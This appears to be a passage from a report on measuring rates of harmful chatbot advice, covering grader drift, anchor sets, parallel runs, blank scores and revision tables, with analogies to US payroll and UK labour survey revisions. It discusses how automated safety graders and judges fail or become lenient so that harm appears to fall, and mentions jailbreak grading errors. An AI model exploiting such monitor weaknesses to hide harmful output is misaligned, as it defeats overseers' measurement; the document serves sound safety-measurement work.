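Detecting a change in the rate of a rare harm requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.10% to 0.08%, the developer needs about 350,000 conversations per group with a perfect grader. With the imaginary grader, it needs about 1.05 million, because false flags add noise. The developer should assign users to groups, not single conversations, since a chatbot with memory carries information from one conversation to the next. Conversations by the same person resemble each other, so the developer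 needs somewhat more conversations than these figures. A two-week comparison can't detect effects that take months to appear, such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

When a feature launches country by country, the *staggered rollout* can substitute for random assignment. Suppose the rate in country A rises from 0.10% to 0.13% when memory launches there. Over the same weeks, the rate in country B, which doesn't have memory yet, rises from 0.12% to 0.13%. Assuming the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel, B's rise suggests that about 0.01 percentage points of A's rise would have happened anyway, and that memory caused the other 0.02. The developer can test this again when memory launches in B a month later, because the rate there should then rise by about 0.02 points too.

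Rerouting conversations to another model can lower the original model's rate of harmful advice even if that model hasn't changed. Suppose a model handles a million conversations, including 10,000 on sensitive subjects. The sensitive conversations produce 500 cases of harmful advice, and the rest produce another 500. The developer then sends the sensitive conversations to a safer model, which gives harmful advice half as often. The original model's rate falls from 0.10% to about 0.05%, while the rate across all million conversations falls only to 0.075%. To avoid overstating the improvement, the developer can count each conversation under the version the user was assigned to, whichever model answered.

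All these comparisons require a dated log of every change to the model, system prompt, memory, tools, routing, sampling rule and grader. The log helps most when the changes fall on different days, since nobody can separate the effects of two changes that went live together. Keeping it up to date is hard. Participants in workshops organised by Rao and colleagues described rapid releases from vendors as a barrier to monitoring new features properly. A developer can also keep the users' side fixed by replaying stored conversations with a new model, though the users can't react to its answers.

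### Anchor sets

A developer can check whether the grader has changed by having it regularly re-grade a fixed anchor set of expert-labelled items. New users and chatbot versions can't alter these items, so if their grades change by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the grader or the software around it.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents an automatic method based on this principle. A cheap language model scores every answer a system gives, and a stronger one, the judge, scores a sample. At regular intervals the judge also re-scores a random item from the anchor set. One betting test detects falling quality in live traffic, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings on the anchors. If the anchor alarm goes off before the quality alarm, or within a set number of items after it (the guard window), the method reports that the judge has changed.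 If the quality alarm goes off and the anchor alarm still hasn't by the end of the window, it reports that the product has changed.

Li tried this on assistant answers and text summaries that people had already rated, in streams of 1,200 items with a change after the 300th. One change replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. The other kept the same judge but instructed it to score more strictly and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The product did not change. The table shows in how many of 60 runs the method correctly identified the judge as the cause.

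| Change to the judge | Anchor set | Guard window (items) | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 50 anchors, one check per 20 items | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| New model | 200 anchors, one check per 5 items | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Stricter instructions | 200 anchors, one check per 5 items | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| Stricter instructions | 200 anchors, one check per 5 items | 300 | 57 | 60 |

A small anchor set can be worse than useless when the judge becomes harsher, because live scores also fall and the quality alarm may go off long before the anchor alarm. In a simulation of this change on assistant answers, the system with the smaller anchor set wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs. A team relying on that result might have withdrawn a good update. The larger set is affordable, since the whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything,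 and the anchors accounted for less than a third of that cost.

For safety, a judge that becomes more lenient is a greater worry than one that becomes stricter, because it makes harm seem to decline. An alarm for falling quality alone can't detect this, but Li's anchor test checks for changes in both directions. If the judge and the product change at about the same time, both alarms can go off within the guard window. The system then attributes the change to the judge, so a real decline in the product can go unnoticed until someone recalibrates the judge and measures again.

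Li's judges gave scores on a scale, so a stricter judge lowers many scores at once. Detecting a change in the grader takes far more anchors when the harm is rare and the grade is yes or no. If the imaginary grader's specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, it will falsely flag an average of 0.2 out of 200 harmless anchors before the change and 0.4 after it, a difference too small to notice.

The developer can measure the effect of a new grader by storing a large random sample of conversations and grading it again. In 100,000 conversations, the old grader flags about 180 and the new one about 280. The two graders therefore disagree on at least 100 conversations, and experts need to read only the disagreements to learn that the extra flags are false. Cases that both graders miss stay hidden, but they don't affect the difference between the two counts.

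Some disagreement is noise, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same item even when its instructions stay the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated this noise from the effect of rewording a judge's instructions. They gave each of 880 items to a judge four times, twice with one wording and twice with another, and subtracted the judge's agreement between runs with the same wording from its agreement between runs with different wordings. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, most of all when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5. Some rewordings were as slight as changing "factually correct" to "accurate". A developer who makes even a small edit to a grader's instructions should therefore treat it as a change of grader and re-grade the stored sample.

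### Linking old and new figures

Replacing a grader can greatly change a measured rate. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared graders on 3,600 stored answers, using the same grading instructions. It reports that the measured success rate of jailbreaks differed 22- to 25-fold because some small grader models labelled compliance with a harmful request as evasion.

Before retiring a grader, a developer can run it alongside its successor on the same live traffic. This *parallel run* shows how much the two graders' results differ, and the developer can use the difference to link the old series of measurements to the new one. The method for linking them depends on the kind of error that changed.

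Suppose harmful advice on the imaginary service falls from 0.20% of conversations in week 1 to 0.10% in week 10. The old grader runs throughout, and in week 10 the developer also runs a new one with a specificity of 99.8%.

| | Week 1 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Flagged by the old grader | 0.26% | 0.18% |
| Flagged by the new grader | Not run | 0.28% |
| Old figure multiplied by the week-10 ratio (1.56) | 0.40% | 0.28% |
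| Old figure plus the week-10 difference (0.10 points) | 0.36% | 0.28% |

Without any link between the two series, the published figure would rise slightly, from 0.26% to 0.28%, over a period when harm halved. Multiplying by the ratio is a common way to join two series, but it gives the wrong answer here because the new grader's extra false flags add about 0.10 points whether harm is common or rare. The new grader would therefore have flagged 0.36% in week 1.

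If both graders have constant error rates, the exact relation between their flagged shares follows from the Rogan–Gladen equations:

$$q_{\text{new}} = \frac{J_{\text{new}}}{J_{\text{old}}}\,q_{\text{old}} + (1 - Sp_{\text{new}}) - \frac{J_{\text{new}}}{J_{\text{old}}}\,(1 - Sp_{\text{old}})$$

A change in the grader's specificity mostly moves the added constant in the link between old and new flagged shares, while a change in sensitivity mostly moves the multiplier. One week of running both graders in parallel isn't enough to estimate both the constant and the multiplier, but grading stored samples from several past weeks is, provided the true rate varied between those weeks. Even a perfect link only puts the flagged shares on the same scale, so the developer still has to correct them for the new grader's errors.

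### Graders that changed without notice

A parallel run requires advance warning, which users of another company's grader may not get. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores how toxic text is, and for years it was the standard tool for measuring toxic output from language models. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used it to rescore about 99,000 prompts that other researchers had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the texts were the same.

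No single ratio could convert the old scores to the new ones, because the size of the drop depended on the cut-off. The original dataset held about 50,000 full sentences that scored above 0.5 and 25,000 that scored above 0.75. After re-scoring, about half as many scored above 0.5, but only a fifth as many scored above 0.75. A researcher who used the stricter cut-off would have seen the number of toxic sentences fall by about 80%, although the sentences themselves had not changed.

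The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark that keeps adding models, had scored each model when adding it. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the stored outputs of all 37 models, the measured rate of toxic output changed for 13 of them, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. HELM had been running for less than six months. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend re-scoring a fixed control set whenever such a benchmark adds a model, and re-scoring everything if the control set's results change.

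Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its model, since people keep inventing slurs and coded insults. But according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), users couldn't choose to stay on an old version and had no complete record of the changes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can still run a new grader on the same texts and compare the scores. This comparison will link the new grader only to the version of Perspective that produced the released scores.

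Language models that companies host for others can change just as abruptly. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could recognise from speech that a child was under 13. In May 2026, partway through the study, OpenAI retired one of the models, GPT-4o Audio Preview, and replaced it with gpt-audio. On one set of recordings, the old model had declined to say whether the speaker was over 13 in 94% of attempts. The new model declined in all 924 attempts across the tests on that group of children.

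Another error came from the software that sent recordings to Google's Gemini. Version 0.4.0 of a Google software library encoded each recording twice, so the model received an unreadable string. Gemini still gave confident age estimates for 70 of 84 clips and described young children as having mature adult voices. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years, while the children's actual ages averaged 7.4. The researchers spent months testing explanations such as background noise, but every test used the same faulty library. With a corrected version, the estimate for one seven-year-old dropped from 48 to 7.

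The researchers noticed the problem because they knew the children's ages. A deployed age check doesn't have that information, but a few anchor recordings would have exposed the fault within minutes after the library was installed. This only works if the anchors pass through the same software as live traffic. Developers should also log library versions and the exact name of each hosted model. They can avoid unannounced replacements by running a grader with downloadable weights on their own machines, though they would then have to update it themselves.

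### Missing scores

Graders sometimes give no answer, and the measured error rate then depends on how those non-answers are counted. On six-second clips, GPT-4o Audio Preview wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 42.5% of its valid answers. The error rate is 14.7% if a product treats every non-answer as a child and 80.1% if it treats every non-answer as an adult, which implies that the model gave a valid answer only about 35% of the time. For gpt-audio, which never answered the question, the same two rules give error rates of 0% and 100%.

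The two extreme rules give limits for what the grader would have flagged if it had answered every time:

$$\frac{\text{flags}}{\text{all items}} \;\le\; \text{complete flagged share} \;\le\; \frac{\text{flags} + \text{blanks}}{\text{all items}}$$

For a rare harm, even a few blanks make these limits very wide. If the imaginary grader returns nothing for 1% of conversations, the flagged share across all conversations could be from 0.18% to 1.18%. The developer can narrow the range by having experts read a random sample of the blanks.

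Leaving out conversations without a valid score is safe only if they are as likely to be harmful as the others, and Leong found evidence that they may not be. The study's safety graders were reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments) per reply, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used all their tokens on reasoning and returned no valid scores for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, the models scored all or nearly all of the prompts.

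Between these limits, blanks were much more common on harmful prompts. At 80 tokens, o3 scored almost all simple harmless prompts but only 13% of harmful ones, which also had strings of attack text attached. Leong's experiment can't show whether the harm, the length or the attack text caused the difference. If the same happened on the imaginary service, the grader would score only 13 of the 100 cases in a sample of 100,000 conversations. The measured rate would be about 0.013% instead of 0.10%, whether the developer dropped the blanks or recorded them as safe.

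Leong's own software recorded blanks as unsafe, which made several models appear to rate every prompt dangerous. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, did the opposite and counted three empty responses from the models it tested as safe refusals. Three blanks hardly matter, but the same rule would give a perfect safety score to a broken model that returned only blanks.

A grader can also refuse to score an answer because the material is sensitive. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that, in tests of a Brazilian language model, Claude as judge refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the tested model had answered. The published safety average was therefore based on four questions, but nothing showed this until the researchers added the counts. Every reported rate should come with the number of items the grader scored and separate counts of refusals,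 empty replies and technical errors.

### When the definition changes

Experts often refine a definition as they read more conversations. Suppose their instructions define harmful advice as recommending something dangerous directly to the user. After a few months, they find role-play characters recommending the same things and decide to count these too. The measured rate then rises, but only because the definition is broader.

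Even an unchanged grader can come to agree less with the standard people want it to apply when users, policies or cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" and describes a system that decides when to revise the grader's instructions, picks expert feedback to learn from and writes a new version. This can keep the grader up to date, but scores from before and after each revision are not directly comparable.

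The developer can handle a new definition much like a new grader. It gives each definition a version number, and experts label one random sample under both definitions. If they find 10 cases per 10,000 conversations under the old definition and 13 under the new one, the new definition raises the measured rate by about 30% in that period. Re-labelling the anchor set can't provide this figure, because cases usually make up a far larger share of an anchor set than of ordinary traffic. The 30% may not hold for earlier months if role-play was less popular then, so the developer should also re-label any samples it still has from those months.

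### The cost of keeping old conversations

Stored samples contain some of the most private things people write. Rao and colleagues note in their review that companies may be legally unable to share activity logs without users' consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Even with names removed, the times and details of activity may still identify someone.

Deleting conversations protects users but can distort the sample. Suppose 100 of 100,000 stored conversations contain harmful advice, and users later delete 30% of those and 5% of the rest. The rate among the remaining conversations is then 0.074% instead of 0.10%. The developer should therefore compare the old and new graders only on conversations that still exist, rather than compare the new grader's rate on those conversations with last year's published figure. Running both graders in parallel avoids long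 storage, because both can score a conversation before the developer deletes it.

Anchor sets also become outdated. After the new trial on the two medicines, an anchor conversation that calls the combination safe has the wrong label, and a grader that correctly flags it will seem to have become worse. Li recommends re-labelling anchors periodically against the current standard. New kinds of conversation, such as those with voice or images, also require new anchors. If the developer replaces a fifth of the set at a time, it can still compare the grader's results before and after on the other four fifths.

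An anchor set loses its value if the grader has been trained on the answers. HelpSteer2, the source of Li's assistant answers, is a public dataset released for training models that score other models' answers. A future grader may well have been trained on the same human ratings used to test it. It could then agree closely with people on the anchors but make many more mistakes on live traffic. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping anchors private and choosing a hosting company that agrees not to train on them. They can also compare the grader's accuracy on the anchors with its accuracy on freshly labelled conversations of the same kind. If it is much more accurate on the anchors, they should replace the set.

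## How do statistical agencies publish figures they expect to revise?

Central banks and governments need to know how many people have jobs now, but a nearly complete count of American jobs takes most of a year to prepare. Statistical agencies therefore publish an early estimate from partial data and correct it as better data arrive. Users can tolerate errors in the early figure if they know roughly how large the errors tend to be and when the correction is due. Google Flu Trends also published early estimates, but for years Google did not adjust them to the official count.

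### Vintages, calendars and notice

A *vintage* is the value of a statistic as published on a given date. In February 2025, for example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lowered its seasonally adjusted figure for employment in March 2024 from 158,106,000 to 157,517,000. *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) shows the two vintages side by side.

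Readers need old vintages, the figures as they stood at earlier dates, to judge how good the early figures were. Google's revised flu chart could not be used for this, because it showed a spring wave that the live service had missed. Researchers also need old vintages to test forecasting methods fairly, because corrected data can make a method look more accurate than it was at the time. This happened with the rule that repeats last week's flu figure.

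The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sets its publication dates in advance. Before anyone outside the agency knew the size of a correction, its *2025 Preliminary Benchmark Revision to Establishment Survey Data* (2025) announced that the correction would be published at 10 a.m. on 9 September 2025. Setting the date beforehand makes it harder to delay bad news. This is useful to BLS, which President Trump had attacked over downward revisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says* (2025).

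BLS also announces changes of method before they take effect. In December 2025, it posted *Upcoming Changes to the Establishment Survey Birth-Death Model*, about a change that would start with the January 2026 figures. With this notice, users could avoid mistaking the effect of the new method for a change in the economy.

### Counting jobs every month

The monthly payroll survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with some 622,000 worksites. According to BLS's *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*, they employ about 26% of everyone on a non-farm payroll. BLS asks how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and uses the answers to estimate growth:

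$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,g_t + B_t$$

Here *E* is total employment, and *g* is this month's employment divided by last month's at the worksites that answered the survey in both months. *B* is an adjustment for businesses that have opened or closed. Suppose those worksites had 30 million jobs last month and have 30.03 million now. Then *g* is 1.001, and if total employment was 157 million last month, the estimate rises by 157,000 jobs before *B* is included. BLS does this separately for each narrow industry and then removes the usual seasonal pattern, such as the large fall in employment every January.

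Many businesses answer late, so the US Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each month's payroll employment figure in each of the next two months, when it also re-estimates the seasonal pattern. These revisions have grown. Decker (2026) calculated in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that the private-sector figure changed by an average of 0.028% between its first and third published versions in 2015 to 2019, and by 0.065% in 2020 to 2025. In 2025 the average was 0.059%, or about 80,000 jobs, and more than 90% of the revision came from the underlying data, mainly late answers.

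BLS calls the third vintage "final", but it makes a larger correction once a year. It replaces its survey estimate for March with a count based mainly on the unemployment-insurance tax records that nearly all US employers must file. These records cover about 97% of the jobs the survey is meant to measure, and BLS fills in the rest from other sources, such as railway pension records. Correcting a fast, partial series to match a slower, more complete one is called a *benchmark revision*. BLS publishes the March revision the following February, about 11 months later.

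The benchmark gives a new level for March only. BLS assumes the error built up steadily over the previous year, so it applies a twelfth of the correction to April, two twelfths to May and so on, up to the full amount in March. For the months after March, it applies the survey's growth rates to the new level and updates the adjustment for openings and closures. As Decker points out, the benchmark therefore adds little information about individual months. If the survey wrongly showed a jump in July, most of the jump stays in the record.

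### Businesses the sample cannot see

In practice, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) can't collect survey data from a new business until the business is at least a year old. Tax records take seven to nine months to reach the list from which BLS draws its sample, and BLS then has to select the business and persuade it to take part. BLS also can't tell from a missing reply whether a business has closed or is ignoring the survey.

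BLS makes up for most of the jobs it misses at new businesses by not subtracting the jobs lost at businesses that close. Suppose sampled businesses had 1,000 jobs last month. Businesses with 980 of those jobs reply and now have 990, about 1% more. The businesses with the other 20 don't reply, and BLS in effect assumes that they grew by 1% too. If they have actually closed, the estimate includes about 20 jobs that no longer exist, but it also leaves out the jobs at businesses that have just opened. The two errors roughly cancel because openings and closures tend to rise and fall together.

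Openings usually create somewhat more jobs than this step allows for. The *birth–death model* forecasts the remainder, *B* in the equation, from about five years of tax records. This forecast can be a large part of the published change. BLS's *CES Net Birth-Death Model* shows that in October 2026 the model contributed 412,000 jobs to a preliminary increase of 1,023,000, before seasonal adjustment. Decker found that in the year to March 2025 the model's forecasts made up more than 70% of the private-sector job growth that BLS first published.

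A forecast based on past records goes wrong when the pattern of business openings changes. From April 2023 to March 2024, the model forecast 1,365,000 jobs, but tax records later showed 1,109,000. This 256,000-job error was a large part of the year's downward benchmark revision of 598,000.

One possible remedy was to let the survey's current growth rate influence the forecast. BLS did this during the pandemic, and again when it recalculated the figures for April to October 2024. In February 2025, BLS's *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* explained that the monthly schedule left too little time for the extra processing. BLS later found a way to do it and made the method standard starting with the January 2026 figures. One risk is that a random error in the survey's growth rate now also affects the forecast, so errors that used to be separate can add up.

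### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

On 9 September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the survey had overstated March 2025 employment by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) put the final correction at 862,000, or 861,000 after allowing for a reconstruction of the banking data. This was the largest correction since 2009. For March 2026, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) gives a preliminary revision of −79,000. The private-sector revision was −178,000, so the survey must have understated government employment by about 99,000. The final figure is due in February 2027.

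An overestimate of 861,000 jobs over 12 months is about 72,000 a month. The survey's standard error for a one-month change is 74,000, so nobody could have distinguished the error from chance in a single month. But random errors partly cancel over a year. If the monthly errors were independent, 12 of them would typically add up to about 257,000 jobs, less than a third of the actual revision. A small error in the same direction every month therefore adds up to much more than readers would expect from the monthly margin of error.

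The change to the birth–death model addresses only part of this problem. Decker calculates that the model caused an average of 82% of the large revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, but only 14% of the 2025 revision. The 2025 share was low partly because BLS had already used the new method for some of the period, which reduced the revision by about 200,000 jobs. Most of the remaining error came from businesses that didn't answer or that reported different numbers to the survey and the tax authorities.

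BLS publishes a "collection rate", which can understate how many businesses don't reply. The rate is the share of actively participating businesses that reply, so a business that refuses from the start doesn't lower it. The final collection rate has been fairly stable, while the response rate, which includes businesses that refuse in its total, has fallen sharply.

The benchmark also contains errors. In 2022 BLS found that some employers of carers for elderly and disabled people had filed wrong figures, and it raised the count for that industry by about 83,000. Changes in definitions can also alter the total. In 2013 a reclassification added about 466,000 jobs in private households to the survey's scope. BLS excludes such changes from its revision statistics. Including this one would have turned a downward revision of 119,000 into an upward revision of about 347,000.

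### Measuring the size and direction of revisions

Two averages summarise a record of revisions. If *P* is the early figure, *L* the later one and *n* the number of periods, then

$$\text{mean revision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (L_t - P_t) \qquad\quad \text{mean absolute revision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t |L_t - P_t|$$

The *mean revision* shows whether early figures tend to be too high or too low. The *mean absolute revision* shows how much they typically change, regardless of direction. If BLS revised a series by +300,000 one year and −300,000 the next, the mean revision would be zero and the mean absolute revision would be 300,000.

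BLS publishes the data needed for both. The table gives the benchmark revisions in thousands of jobs, without the effects of changes in scope.

| March of | Preliminary revision | Final revision | Final minus preliminary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −150 | −81 | +69 |
| 2017 | +95 | +135 | +40 |
| 2018 | +43 | −16 | −59 |
| 2019 | −501 | −489 | +12 |
| 2020 | −173 | −121 | +52 |
| 2021 | −166 | −7 | +159 |
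| 2022 | +462 | +506 | +44 |
| 2023 | −306 | −187 | +119 |
| 2024 | −818 | −598 | +220 |
| 2025 | −911 | −861 | +50 |
| 2026 | −79 | Due February 2027 | |

The ten final revisions have a mean of −172,000 and a mean absolute value of 300,000. Eight of the ten were downward, which is only weak evidence that the survey tends to overestimate employment. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur in about one decade in nine.

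Whether an error of 300,000 jobs is large depends on how the figure is used. It is about 0.2% of all jobs, so Decker reasonably calls the payroll survey highly accurate. But most people read the monthly report to learn how fast employment is growing. The February 2026 revisions cut job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, although they changed the total number of jobs by well under 1% (Reuters, 2026). Safety figures have the same problem when developers use them to show improvement, because an error small enough to accept in a rate can still be larger than the change in that rate.

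### News or noise?

Two early figures can have the same mean absolute revision for different reasons. In 1986 the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro tested two explanations on US gross national product, a close relative of GDP. If revisions are *news*, the early figure was the best forecast anyone could make at the time, and it changed only because new information arrived. If they are *noise*, the early figure was the later one plus a measurement error:

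$$\text{news: } L_t = P_t + v_t \qquad\qquad \text{noise: } P_t = L_t + e_t$$

Under news, the revision *v* is unrelated to the early figure *P*. Under noise, the error *e* is unrelated to the later figure *L*. Each explanation can be tested by fitting a straight line to past revisions:

$$L_t - P_t = a + b\,P_t \qquad\qquad L_t - P_t = c + d\,L_t$$

If revisions are news, *a* and *b* should be close to zero, because nobody could have predicted the revision from what was known at the time. If they are noise, *c* and *d* should be close to zero and *b* should be negative, because an unusually high early figure probably contains a positive error. Real revisions can mix news and noise, and so fail both tests.

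The difference affects how people should read the first figure. Suppose a chatbot's true weekly rate of harmful advice varies around 0.10% with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, and the first estimate adds random error of the same size. On average, half of the first estimate's distance from 0.10% is error, so *b* is −0.5. When the first figure is 0.12%, the best guess of the true rate is 0.11%, and the developer should have published that instead. If the revisions were news, 0.12% would already be the best guess.

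Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to gross national product were large but unpredictable, as they would be if they reflected new information. By contrast, a careful reader could have guessed which way the preliminary payroll benchmarks of the past decade would change. The final revision was higher than the preliminary one in nine years out of ten, by 71,000 jobs on average. A split this uneven would occur by chance in about one decade in 50.

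The pattern may not last, since the average difference from 2000 to 2015 was only about 2,000 jobs. It may come from later corrections to the tax records, which BLS takes into account before the final benchmark. If the recent pattern holds, the preliminary −79,000 for March 2026 will end up near zero.

### Late benchmarks and missing ones

The payroll survey has an unusually good benchmark. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP in successive months, then revises them annually as fuller data come in. Decker found that annual revisions since 2004 have averaged 0.7% of GDP in absolute terms, compared with 0.3% for private payrolls. GDP combines many sources, and better data for some of them take years to arrive. In February 2026, payroll figures reflected a near-complete count up to March 2025, but two monthly surveys used to estimate GDP,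 one of retailers and one of manufacturers, had been matched to annual data only up to 2022.

The US unemployment rate comes from a survey of households. It has no benchmark, because no administrative record covers everyone who is looking for work, so its figures don't undergo large annual corrections. Decker warns against treating this as a sign of accuracy. The kind of error that eventually becomes visible in the payroll survey might never be found in the unemployment rate. Published rates of harmful chatbot behaviour are closer to the unemployment rate in this respect.

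### The UK Labour Force Survey

The Labour Force Survey, Britain's main household survey of employment, shows what can happen without a benchmark. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) interviews each household five times, at three-month intervals, to estimate rates of employment, unemployment and economic inactivity. City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation* reports that the response rate fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023.

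Figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) imply that the number of people in the dataset fell from about 84,000 at the end of 2019 to 44,000 in the summer of 2023. The estimates became so unreliable that ONS suspended publications based on the survey from October 2023 to February 2024. The estimates also lost their status as *accredited official statistics*, a label the UK's statistics regulator gives to figures that meet its standards of trustworthiness, quality and value.

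The Office for National Statistics (ONS) returned to face-to-face interviews, paid households more to take part, hired interviewers and approached more addresses. By early 2026 the dataset was back to 80,078 people, including some whose earlier answers ONS had carried forward. However, ONS (2026) puts the response rate in Great Britain at only 25.1%, excluding those carried-forward cases. The number of responses recovered faster than the rate partly because ONS had enlarged the sample.

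A larger sample gives more precise estimates, but it can still be unrepresentative. Suppose 5% of people are unemployed, and 20% of the unemployed respond to a survey, compared with 25% of everyone else. The unemployed then make up only about 4% of responses, however large the sample is. Weighting responses by age, sex and region corrects only the part of this gap that those characteristics explain. In an earlier update, the Office for National Statistics found that the mix of respondents was still less representative than before the pandemic. The confidence intervals for employment and inactivity have since returned to their old width, but they don't measure errors caused by differences in who responds.

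The repairs also made trends harder to interpret. Because each household stays in the survey for five rounds, a change in fieldwork takes at least 15 months to affect the whole sample. ONS warns that better data collection has probably moved the published figures, so some of the apparent change in the labour market since 2023 comes from changes to the survey.

In August 2026, McKeown and Woolford told the regulator in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs* that ONS would not seek to regain accreditation for the old survey and would concentrate on its replacement. The regulator's head then changed the accreditation's status from "suspended" to "cancelled". He explained in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford* that the decision didn't reflect concerns about quality. The decision also applied to other statistics that rely heavily on the survey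 or its annual companion, so a fault in one widely used source affected figures that most readers would never connect with it, including Scotland's healthy life expectancy and the UK's trade union membership.

The replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, is mainly online. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) describes a core questionnaire of about 15 minutes on work, and a separate, larger survey on wider subjects. In July 2025, ONS began a cross-over survey that compares results from the old and new questionnaires to measure how the new design changes the answers. By April 2026, ONS had not published the findings, and the regulator judged that ONS had fully met only four of twelve earlier recommendations.

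ONS assessed the new survey in July 2026 and concluded it wasn't ready. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) lists unresolved problems with industry and occupation data and with consistency across the UK. A second full assessment is due in July 2027. If it goes well, ONS will switch its headline figures in November 2027, more than two years after the mid-2025 date it once hoped for.

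Until then ONS has to run both surveys, which provides the data for linking the old series to the new one but strains both surveys. In May 2026 it assigned too few telephone interviewers to the old survey, so it had to carry forward previous answers for about 4,000 more people than usual. When ONS removed a similar number of carried-forward responses and reweighted the remaining ones, the unemployment rate changed from 4.87% to 4.76%. ONS considers the effect on the headline rates minimal, but found a small, noticeable effect on total hours worked. A chatbot developer can run two automated graders at once cheaply, but would face a similar strain if the same few experts had to label conversations for both.

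### A revision table for the imaginary service

The imaginary chatbot service could publish its weekly rate of harmful advice in two vintages. The first, published the day after the week ends, is based on the automated grader's results, corrected for its known error rates. The second, published four weeks later, is based on 10,000 expert labels, divided between flagged and unflagged conversations as in the earlier example. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.100%, but an update at the start of week 4 lowers the grader's specificity from 99.9% to 99.88%, and nobody notices.

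| Week | First figure | Expert-labelled figure | Revision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101% | 0.108% | +0.007 |
| 2 | 0.099% | 0.094% | −0.005 |
| 3 | 0.100% | 0.103% | +0.003 |
| 4 | 0.125% | 0.097% | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.126% | 0.109% | −0.017 |
| 6 | 0.124% | 0.092% | −0.032 |

Over the six weeks, the mean revision is −0.012 points and the mean absolute revision is 0.015. The revisions are small and mixed in sign in the first three weeks, but all negative in the last three, when they average −0.026. The first figures showed harm rising by a quarter, but the expert labels show no such rise.

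In weeks 1 to 3, however, the expert-labelled figures are further from the truth than the first figures. The grader reads all 10 million conversations, so its corrected figure has very little random error as long as its error rates hold. The expert-labelled figure has a 95% margin of about 0.018 points either way. Replacing every first figure with the expert-labelled one would therefore make the figures for weeks 1 to 3 less accurate. Even in week 5, the revision of −0.017 could be due to chance.

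The developer can do better by averaging the revisions across weeks. The average for weeks 4 to 6 is −0.026 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.010, so it is clearly more than chance. Subtracting 0.026 from each week's first figure gives 0.099%, 0.100% and 0.098%, close to the true rate. BLS does something similar when it takes the level from the tax records and the monthly changes from the survey.

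The developer should apply the full correction from the day the grader update went live, because the update affects every later week equally. BLS assumes its error grew steadily because each month's employment estimate starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. Phasing in the grader correction the same way over weeks 1 to 6 would lower the first three figures, which were right, and leave week 4 too high. A dated log of grader changes would show which week the correction should start from.

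Sampling error in the second figure also distorts the Mankiw and Shapiro test. When the experts happen to find too many cases, the second figure and the revision are both too high. The resulting correlation looks like evidence of news, even though the experts have learned nothing new about the true rate. The developer should allow for this error in the expert labels before interpreting the result.

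### Where the comparison fails

BLS can measure the survey's error because the law requires employers to report how many people they employ for a different purpose. No comparable record of harmful advice exists. Users often don't know that advice was bad, and those who do have no duty to report it. The developer's best substitute is to have experts read another sample, though they may disagree. If the experts consistently overlook a kind of harm, such as harm in a language none of them speaks well, the revisions will be small even though the published rate is wrong.

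The payroll survey also measures something that changes more slowly than a chatbot. A job in March 2025 was much the same as a job in March 2024, so a correction that arrived 11 months late still improved the record. Over 11 months, a chatbot's developer may replace the model several times, add voice or memory and attract different users. A correction that late would improve the chatbot's historical record too, but it might describe a product that no longer exists.

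Past revisions are less informative for an AI developer than for a statistical agency because the developer's model changes so often. BLS's table of benchmark revisions goes back to 1979, but even ten years of it give only weak evidence about bias. A developer that changes its model every few months has perhaps a dozen weekly revisions for each version. The grader's error rates may also differ for the next model, so a small mean absolute revision under the old model doesn't guarantee an accurate first figure under the new one.

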